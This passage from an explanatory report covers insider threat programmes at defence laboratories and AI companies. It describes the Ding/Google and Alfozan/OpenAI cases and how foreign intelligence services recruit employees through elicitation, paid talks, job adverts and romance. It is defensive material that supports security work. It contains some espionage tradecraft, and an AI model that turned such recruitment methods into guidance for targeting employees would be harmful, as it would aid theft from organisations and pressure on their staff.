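# Insider threat programmes in AI and defence research: protecting secrets from recruited or compelled employees

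## What is an insider threat programme, and what does it protect?

An insider threat programme is the staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to try to prevent, detect and stop harm by people it has trusted with access. The United States has required its own agencies to have such programmes since 2011. Defence laboratories need them because foreign states want weapon designs, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now hold secrets that the same states want. Some employees give such secrets away for money or belief, while others do so because a government has leverage over them or their families. A programme that deals well with the first group may do little about the second.

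An insider here means a person who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. This includes a cleaner with a badge and a researcher who resigned last year. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on insider threats, used a much narrower definition, under which an insider was someone who exploited, or intended to exploit, legitimate access. It widened the definition because harm also comes from mistakes, and because the old one failed to separate the workforce as a whole from the few dangerous people in it. Some specialists keep the older sense. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust. It also extends the term to AI models that organisations trust with access, but here the term always means a human being. One advantage of the wider definition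 is that calling someone an insider doesn't accuse them of anything.

### Five kinds of insider

Careless insiders give away secrets without meaning any harm. For example, a friendly stranger at a conference dinner might ask an engineer why her company's long training runs have stopped failing, and she might explain because she is pleased by the interest. Intelligence officers call the stranger's technique elicitation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes this as a particular danger in AI, where people are used to open discussion and may not know which technical details their employer regards as secret.

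A self-interested thief steals for his own benefit. For example, a chip designer who was passed over for promotion might copy circuit layouts before leaving to found a company. No government has asked him for anything, though one may later offer to invest.

A recruited employee agrees to help a foreign state or its agents. For example, an engineer at a missile laboratory who is short of money might write paid market reports for a consultancy abroad. The client's questions become more specific, and by the time it asks for test data, the engineer has realised who the client is but continues anyway. Money is only one motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow for money, with Ana Montes, the Pentagon analyst who spied for Cuba out of political conviction.

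A compelled employee helps an outsider obtain secrets because of a legal duty, a threat, or pressure on relatives. For example, a researcher at an AI company may like her job and wish her employer well, but then her father calls from the country where she grew up. He says a security officer came to the flat, asked what she works on, and mentioned his pension, implying that he could lose it.

A planted insider already works for an adversary's intelligence service when he applies for the job. The service might, for example, pay for a student's doctorate, coach him for interviews and wait until a weapons laboratory hires him. This is slow and expensive, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate it highly effective, and a service can train such people long before it chooses a target.

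People move between these categories. An adversary may talk someone into a small favour, then reveal that it was a crime and threaten to report it, which turns a recruited employee into a compelled one. Loyalties also shift over the years, and NPSA warns employers in *Personnel Security* about staff who joined with no malicious intent but developed it later.

There is little good evidence on how common each kind is. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0 per cent of the insiders in a collection of roughly 1,100 known cases. Since "outsiders" covers more than foreign states, the share working for a state must be smaller, at least among insiders who were caught, and a competent spy is less likely to be caught than a careless embezzler.

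Only 4.6 per cent of the insiders in the same collection showed signs of being disgruntled, which is a warning against relying on morale. Fair pay and decent management are worth having anyway and may well keep the chip designer honest, but they would not protect the researcher threatened through a visit to her father, because she is already content. The prospect of prosecution also works poorly on her, because it adds a second threat and gives her a reason to tell nobody. Training could help the engineer at the conference dinner, but would be wasted on the planted student, who already knows more about espionage than it would teach him. Checks before hiring might expose the student, but would have found nothing on the missile engineer, whose consultancy work began years after he joined. Of these measures, only limits on what any one person can access work the same way whatever the motive.

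### What there is to steal

An AI company's most obvious target for theft is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They amount to one large file, and whoever copies it can run the model at once without doing any research. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are also very valuable. Across language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to the figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use.

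One report argues that an insight can be worth more than a model, because a thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the method before it was published could have improved every model it trained from then on. But a stolen training recipe is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could sell it. Some insights also give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else has the same idea.

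Insights are hard to guard because even valuable ones can be small. Specialists at RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. It would also fit on a page of notes. Security staff can keep model weights on a few servers and watch for a very large file being moved, but they have no comparable way to monitor what a researcher remembers and takes with her when she changes jobs.

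Source code falls between the two. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines, which nobody memorises, but the one trick that matters may take only a sentence to describe. The same is true of chip and weapon designs. The drawings and simulation files are bulky, and a laboratory can lock them up and log who opens them. But knowing which alloy cracked in testing, or why the team abandoned a layout, would save a competitor months, and everyone who was there can remember that much.

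Secrecy law has long protected weapons research, while most of what an AI company knows is ordinary commercial property, but official attitudes have been changing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a presidential directive for agencies to protect the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and the data centres that support them from foreign adversaries.

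### Why defences against outsiders fail

Passwords, firewalls, fences and badge readers keep out people who lack permission, but an insider already has it. An engineer who copies a design logs in under her own name, from her own desk, to a system she uses every day, so the login is genuine. Martin and Mercer list other advantages an insider has over an intruder: colleagues trust her, she understands the organisation and its security arrangements, and she may have authority over other staff. They think the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside body, such as a hostile intelligence service. An insider working for such a service has an employee's access as well as the patience and expertise of a state.

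Improving physical and cyber security may increase insider risk, because it makes recruiting an insider a more attractive way in, as NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance* observes. Similarly, the twenty AI and security experts who took part in a RAND study consistently ranked human intelligence, which means working on people instead of machines, as the top threat to algorithmic insights. Their ranking is based on informed opinion, not a count of thefts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because one knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal an insight. For that reason, RAND's five-level security scale treats an insider threat programme as essential from the third level up.

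### How the American programme began

The modern programme grew out of a leak to the public. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, passed hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. Manning had a security clearance and a legitimate account on the network.

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011, after a seven-month review. The White House's *Fact Sheet* from that day ties the order to the WikiLeaks disclosures and describes work already under way: agencies had cut the number of people who could use removable media such as memory sticks, and were starting to match each person's access to their role. It also limits how far such restrictions should go, because the White House wanted to preserve the intelligence sharing between agencies that the government had pushed for after the attacks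 of September 2001. When many people must have access to secret material, protecting it depends in large part on monitoring how they use it, which helps explain the design of the programmes that followed.

*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to name a senior official to oversee this work, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report each year on its compliance. It also created an Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one year to write minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The order bars the programmes and the task force from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

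A presidential memorandum sent the standards to agencies in November 2012. The standards cover contractors' staff who use the government's classified networks. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared contractors, also told companies to expect duties of their own in a notice titled *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*.

Manning did not work for a foreign state or sell anything, and so fits none of the five kinds above, but the case still influenced the rules. Their definition of the threat includes espionage, terrorism and people who do harm "unwittingly", but they are meant to protect classified information, especially on computer networks. That description fits what Manning took far better than it fits an idea that an AI researcher can repeat in conversation.

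### The parts of a programme

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) sets out the standards in full. They begin with the senior official, who writes the agency's policy, oversees the programme and reports every year to the head of the agency on progress, resources and obstacles.

An insider threat programme also has a central team with the right to see records that agencies usually keep apart. The security office can provide background files, polygraph reports, door records, and records of foreign travel, foreign contacts and financial disclosures. The computer department supplies access levels, audit data, print logs and records of unauthorised use of removable media, and the personnel department supplies payroll, disciplinary files and requests to do outside work. A large print job, a debt or an unreported trip usually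 has an ordinary explanation, so the team's purpose is to notice when all three involve the same person.

Agencies must also be able to monitor what users do on every classified network. They must disclose the monitoring in an on-screen banner and have cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging it. Every cleared employee is trained within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and again each year, on how adversaries recruit insiders, which behaviour should cause concern and where to report it. The team's staff also learn when the law requires them to refer a case to outside investigators. Agencies must consult lawyers and civil liberties officials throughout, and only team members who need a record for their work may open it.

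These requirements are a minimum. The task force later added a maturity framework, a set of further measures from which each agency chooses those that suit it. Official advice continues to change. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* that the US government's cybersecurity agency released a new edition in September 2026, with new case studies.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of a programme work together. Monitoring software at a government propulsion laboratory flags an engineer who printed 200 pages late on a Thursday from a project she had left in the spring. The alert goes to the central team, where an analyst checks the print log to see which documents she chose, then the door records, which show she was in the building until eleven. She could be spying, or she could be helping former colleagues with a report. Her personnel file shows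 good appraisals and no disciplinary trouble, and her security file shows one trip abroad, in August, to see her parents, which she reported as required.

The team opens an inquiry and keeps control of it, so that an anxious supervisor does not start his own. Somebody asks the project's head whether he wanted the pages. If he did, the analyst records the answer and closes the inquiry, and the engineer may never hear of it. If he did not, and nobody can find them, the laboratory has to consider Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995, under which agencies tell the FBI when classified information may have reached a foreign power. The FBI leads the inquiry from that point.

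Suppose instead that the engineer has printed nothing, but comes to the team and says that an officer questioned her parents about her job during the August visit and has phoned twice since. The team could not have learned this from any log. Under the standards, she has somewhere to report it and the team has a route to the FBI, but the laboratory decides what to do for her or her parents. Before coming forward, she has probably wondered whether she will lose her clearance for doing so.

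## What happened in the known cases at AI companies?

Two criminal cases in San Francisco give the fullest public picture of what an insider can do at a leading AI company. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing designs for AI supercomputers. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of planting a recording device in a room where executives met. Alfozan has not stood trial and is presumed innocent. The authorities suspected in both cases that a foreign state was involved, but a judge has since ruled that they failed to prove this against Ding, and their charges against Alfozan do not include it.

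### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software for data centres where thousands of chips work together to train AI models. The job gave him good reason to read internal documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that coordinate them.

By August 2020 Ding was writing to a recruiter in China, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. One of the recruiter's contacts, a start-up named Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, needed a chief technology officer, and Ding spoke to its chairman, Yuan Ye, by video in May 2022. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files of Google material to a personal cloud account.

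The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the last of these uploads to 2 May 2023. By then he had taken 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to the government's figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These covered Google's own AI chip (the Tensor Processing Unit), systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but they did not include model weights.

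Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), a bonus and shares. In August 2022 Yuan asked whether he could tell the software team about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Under American law, however, a memorised secret can still be a trade secret, though an employer would find its theft much harder to prove than the theft of documents.

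Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors while still working for Google. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing very large groups of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors told the jury that he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee, and answered the firm's email himself from an account in the vice-president's name.

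MiraclePlus accepted him and took 7 per cent of Zhisuan. On 24 November 2023 he presented Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing, where he claimed on a slide that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms on that scale. Five days later he sent colleagues a company document that described Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Most of Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies date from that autumn. He discussed an investment of 10 million yuan with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer in his presentation. Around December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the government schemes that offer researchers abroad salaries, funding or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge to China. He wrote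 that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

### How Google found out

Ding uploaded files for almost a year even though Google had many of the controls a security adviser would recommend. The indictment lists guards, badge readers, logs of file transfers, limits on network access for staff travelling to China, and regular training on trade secrets.

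Google first detected an upload by Ding on about 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files (66, according to The Wire China) to a second personal account from China. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. for Ding. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding told him that he wanted a record of his own work and had no other job. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

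A colleague had scanned Ding's badge in California on three days that week, including the day of the call, so door records would have been misleading. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of his former interns.

On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google received a tip that he had appeared in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The company cut off his access, locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

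The interview was the most damaging failure. Google already had the logs it would use to expose Ding three weeks later, but it accepted his word about the files and did not find the earlier uploads. The delay also gave him time to download the stolen files to his own computer. He did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which places the download after the interview.

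Other controls depended on Ding's honesty. Google's contracts forbade competing work, but he did not tell the company about Rongshu or Zhisuan. The deletion statement also relied on his word alone.

Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how well Google restricted access to the documents. Prosecutors said that only staff whose jobs required it could open the most sensitive material. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some had no confidentiality label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him, so it must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, as the law requires. That legal standard is much lower than the level of security needed to keep the information from a foreign intelligence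 service.

Google was also lucky that Ding drew attention to himself. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant and had gone on "a marketing spree". The tip came because Ding needed investors and had to appear in public to find them. An employee passing the same files to an intelligence service would have had no reason to go on stage.

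### Why the espionage convictions fell

American law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission and meant to benefit someone other than its owner. For economic espionage, they must also show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls (an "instrumentality"). Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each count of economic espionage up to 15 years and $5 million.

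Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria expressed doubts about the new charges in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go to trial. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

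The espionage convictions failed because of timing. The government told the jury that Ding stole the secrets when he uploaded them, between May 2022 and April 2023. Its evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors therefore had to persuade the court that he already had the Chinese government in mind months before he approached any part of it. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called this a "real stretch".

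Prosecutors made two arguments to get round the problem. They argued that a jury could reasonably believe Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was clearly courting state customers. Chhabria had already questioned the second argument in May. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that he could not see how moving files Ding had already stolen amounted to stealing them again. In June he added that the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

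Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he reasoned that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

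The ruling does not exclude the possibility that China would have benefited. If Zhisuan had succeeded, a state-owned customer might have ended up with a supercomputer built on Google's designs. But the law required proof of what Ding intended or knew when he took the files, and a plan he formed afterwards could not prove that.

A clear link to a state does not guarantee a conviction either. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and gave up the right to bring the charges again, as the law firm Sidley describes in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

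On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

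Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files from Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for a theft with no foreign element, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced*. One comparison proves little about sentencing, but without the espionage counts, Ding's punishment was in the range of an ordinary commercial case. It was light for a theft that prosecutors had presented as a threat to national security.

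Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors also had the right to appeal against the acquittal, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard they would have to meet demanding.

Outside the criminal courts, the State Department imposed sanctions on 19 October on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. They were imposed under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that targets foreign people and companies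 that take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets or benefit from them. The law covers private companies and does not require proof that a government was meant to gain, the question on which the espionage counts failed. Beijing objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

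OpenAI employs a team to search its offices for hidden surveillance equipment. On 30 September 2026 the team found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room, as Forlini reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government. A microphone there could pick up algorithmic insights even if the company's files were well protected.

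The FBI identified the suspect as Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen. After five years at Meta, he had joined OpenAI in 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. According to the FBI, between 24 and 30 September he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building and installing recording equipment. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and where executives met.

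OpenAI described the device as sophisticated and encrypted. The device in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists and developers, so the hardware gives little indication of who was behind it. If the chatbot allegation is true, it is weak evidence against direction by an intelligence service, since a spy working for one should not need to ask a chatbot how to make a bug.

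On 5 October, the FBI alleges, Alfozan returned to the room and looked behind the television, but the device was gone. A security camera filmed him. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second, similar device in another room. Forlini treats his return as a further breakdown in security. OpenAI says it coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and that before then it had restricted his access, placed him on leave and taken back his equipment. Whether the visit was a lapse depends on when the company identified him. If it did not yet know who had planted the device, the footage may have helped it find out.

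The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets, economic espionage or acting for a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. At the time of the arrest, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that any information had leaked.

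The suspicion of a Saudi connection comes mainly from a memo prosecutors filed on 18 October, asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they have not named. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, he replied that he would wait until his shares vested.

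Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, about finding a flat, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, the start of his parental leave. After the arrest, prosecutors say, a Saudi military official paid for the family's flight home.

These facts are consistent with espionage, but they are also what one would expect of a man who planned to move home for a better job. The royal's messages fit the second explanation somewhat better, because a government with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, and the royal kept asking when he would leave. But a recruit could have been expected to bring secrets with him, and investigators may have messages they have not made public.

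Most of the court argument so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that on 19 October Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not appear for trial and ordered him held without bail. One of the prosecutors' arguments was that the Saudi consulate had offered to help pay his bail through a bond company, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Bail gives a defendant a financial reason to appear for trial, but not if a government covers the loss.

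In November his lawyer, David Rizk, again asked the court to release Alfozan, writing that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

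The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The bail ruling decides only whether Alfozan must wait for trial in jail. It does not clear him of the charge or prevent prosecutors from adding others.

Prosecutors moved the next day to revoke the release of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to flee as before. His lawyer answered that he was complying with every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court had not ruled on the motion when KQED published *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) on 3 December, the day of the hearing.

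### How much did states direct?

Some thefts from AI companies do not involve a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, another American company. The early stages of a theft for a foreign government might look much the same to the employer, with an engineer copying files shortly before leaving.

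Of the five kinds of insider, Ding comes closest to the self-interested thief. A private start-up recruited him, and he then founded his own company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Alfozan's case is too recent to classify. If the government obtains evidence that he acted for Saudi Arabia, it could charge him with acting as an illegal Saudi agent. The same US Attorney's office once brought that charge against two former Twitter employees accused of supplying information about users, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*.

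Neither case contains a public allegation that anyone threatened the employee, pressured his relatives or invoked a legal duty to help. The lack of such allegations is weak evidence that compulsion is rare. A compelled employee has strong reasons to keep quiet and would not need to advertise for investors. Governments also sometimes prefer to watch a suspected spy, or send him home, rather than reveal what they know in open court.

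Ding's case suggests that a state can gain from theft without directing it. China's published plans showed him which technology the government wanted, its talent programme offered rewards to people who brought it, and state-owned companies were possible customers. An ambitious engineer could work out what to do from that, and prosecutors would have found no instruction from Beijing if they had looked for one.

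## How do foreign states recruit employees?

Ding looked for state customers himself, but intelligence services also seek out employees. In 2021 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), was tried in Cincinnati. James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told the jury that every intelligence service recruits spies through the same "step-by-step process", which he called the recruitment cycle. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), which rejected Xu's appeal, sets out much of the evidence.

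A recruiter starts by finding someone with access to the secret. He then tries to judge what might persuade that person, such as debt, ambition, loneliness or loyalty to another country. Next he builds a relationship, often using a false name and a respectable job title. He first asks for something harmless, such as a talk or a summary of published research, and pays for it. He asks for secret material later, once the employee has accepted his money and got used to agreeing to his requests.

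People who receive a small favour feel obliged to return it, and recruiters exploit this, according to research cited in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department. Over a series of exchanges, people can go from giving trivial help to sharing sensitive information.

Recruitment can take months or years, so an employer has several chances to interrupt it. The best time is before the employee has done anything wrong. An engineer who has only received a flattering invitation can mention it to a security officer at little risk. Once she has handed over a restricted document, she could go to prison if she tells anyone, and the recruiter can use that against her.

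### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu's job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018 he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign companies to give paid talks in China, and he generally chose people with connections to the country. His targets included employees of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran. Specialists from China's state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing discussed the technology with Xu before a visit, then met the guest. Afterwards they assessed what they had learned and what to ask for next.

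Xu also had help choosing people. He gave at least nine names to Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, and Ji sent back background reports on them, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn message from a man who claimed to run the Nanjing university's international office. Zheng specialised in GE's composite fan blades for jet engines, a technology that no other company had managed to copy. The man invited him to give a talk, and Zheng agreed, combining it with a visit to his family in China. He warned his host that he had signed an agreement not to discuss his work or share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five of GE's export-controlled training files to his own computer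 without permission.

In China, the host introduced Zheng to Xu, who was posing as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science association. Zheng received $3,500 for his travel and his talk, and Xu told him he was welcome to come back and give more talks.

The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. According to the court, he then wrote to Xu as the FBI directed, although the Justice Department says agents posed as him. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about system specifications and the design process. The FBI, with GE's cooperation, replied by sending a two-page company document that carried a warning about disclosing proprietary information.

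Xu's requests then grew quickly. In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. After receiving it, he asked Zheng to copy files onto a portable drive and bring the computer to a meeting. Olson told the jury that an officer who presses for more cooperation wants to see how the target will respond, so each request also tests whether a larger one might succeed.

Zheng said he could not come to China that spring because GE was sending him to Europe. Xu agreed to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 at the FBI's request. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and several blank memory cards. Investigators also found photographs of Zheng and his family, and a handwritten list of questions about the fan blades.

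Xu received 20 years in prison, while Ding, an insider, received less than a year. The judge in Xu's case assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, and so estimated that Xu had intended to cost GE about $50 million. On appeal, Xu complained that other people convicted of stealing trade secrets had received much shorter sentences. The Sixth Circuit replied that those people were company insiders, whereas Xu was a spy who had targeted one foreign company after another for five years.

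GE had at least two chances to step in before the FBI did. If Zheng had reported the LinkedIn message, a security officer could have told him to decline or helped him prepare a talk that revealed no secrets. An alert about the five files might have led GE to speak to him before he boarded the plane. Xu's colleagues also hacked or copied visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the MSS took the visitors to dinner, so even an employee who refused every improper request could have lost his employer's secrets. GE could have protected itself against this by making sure that staff travelled without sensitive files.

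The arrest depended on Zheng's help. Many employers would have immediately dismissed him for hiding the invitation and taking files without permission, leaving Xu free to look for another contact.

### Recruitment through job sites

Intelligence officers can now find recruits by advertising jobs and waiting for candidates to apply. On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint warning about China's military intelligence services. It describes officers and their affiliates who pose as staff of private consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for defence or foreign policy analysts. They then press successful candidates to provide "non-public" information for unnamed clients.

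Five Eyes agencies counted thousands of job adverts that they say Chinese spies use to recruit insiders, and the front companies involved claim to be based outside China, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* lists LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork among the platforms used. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such accusations as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

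Foreign states have long recruited people by paying them to write reports for a client whose real identity is hidden. Herbig describes James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer who started a consulting business in the 1990s and only ever had one client. A friend from his country club, Tai Shen Kuo, paid him $800 to $1,500 each for opinion papers. Kuo said they were for an academic in Hong Kong, but the contact worked for the Chinese government. In 2001 Fondren took a job with the US Pacific Command's office in Washington and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing the papers, and some of the later ones contained classified information. The FBI caught him only because it was following Kuo, whose name had turned up in another spy's address book.

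Kuo had to meet Fondren, befriend him and find out what he knew. A job advert saves a recruiter much of that work, because applicants describe their access in their CVs and show by applying that they want money or a new job. Adverts also reach former employees. Former government and military staff are among the targets, according to CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), the Canadian agency's notice of the warning. They may remember a great deal, and no employer is monitoring them.

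The agencies wrote mainly for people in government and the armed forces, but their warning extends to anyone with privileged information. An AI engineer could easily receive an offer of paid "market research" on training methods. She would probably answer it from her own computer at home, which her employer would not monitor. A company's best protection is to have clear rules on outside work and someone who can quickly check whether a client is genuine, without treating employees who ask as disloyal.

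### Personal relationships and the Nvidia affair

A recruiter can also use romance. In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference. They became lovers, and he took classified documents home to help answer her questions, which she said were for her research. His clearance required him to disclose the relationship, but he reported her under a man's name. He pleaded guilty and received 87 months in prison. It is unclear whether anyone sent the woman. Newspapers called the affair a honey trap, but Herbig notes that prosecutors neither charged her nor revealed her name.

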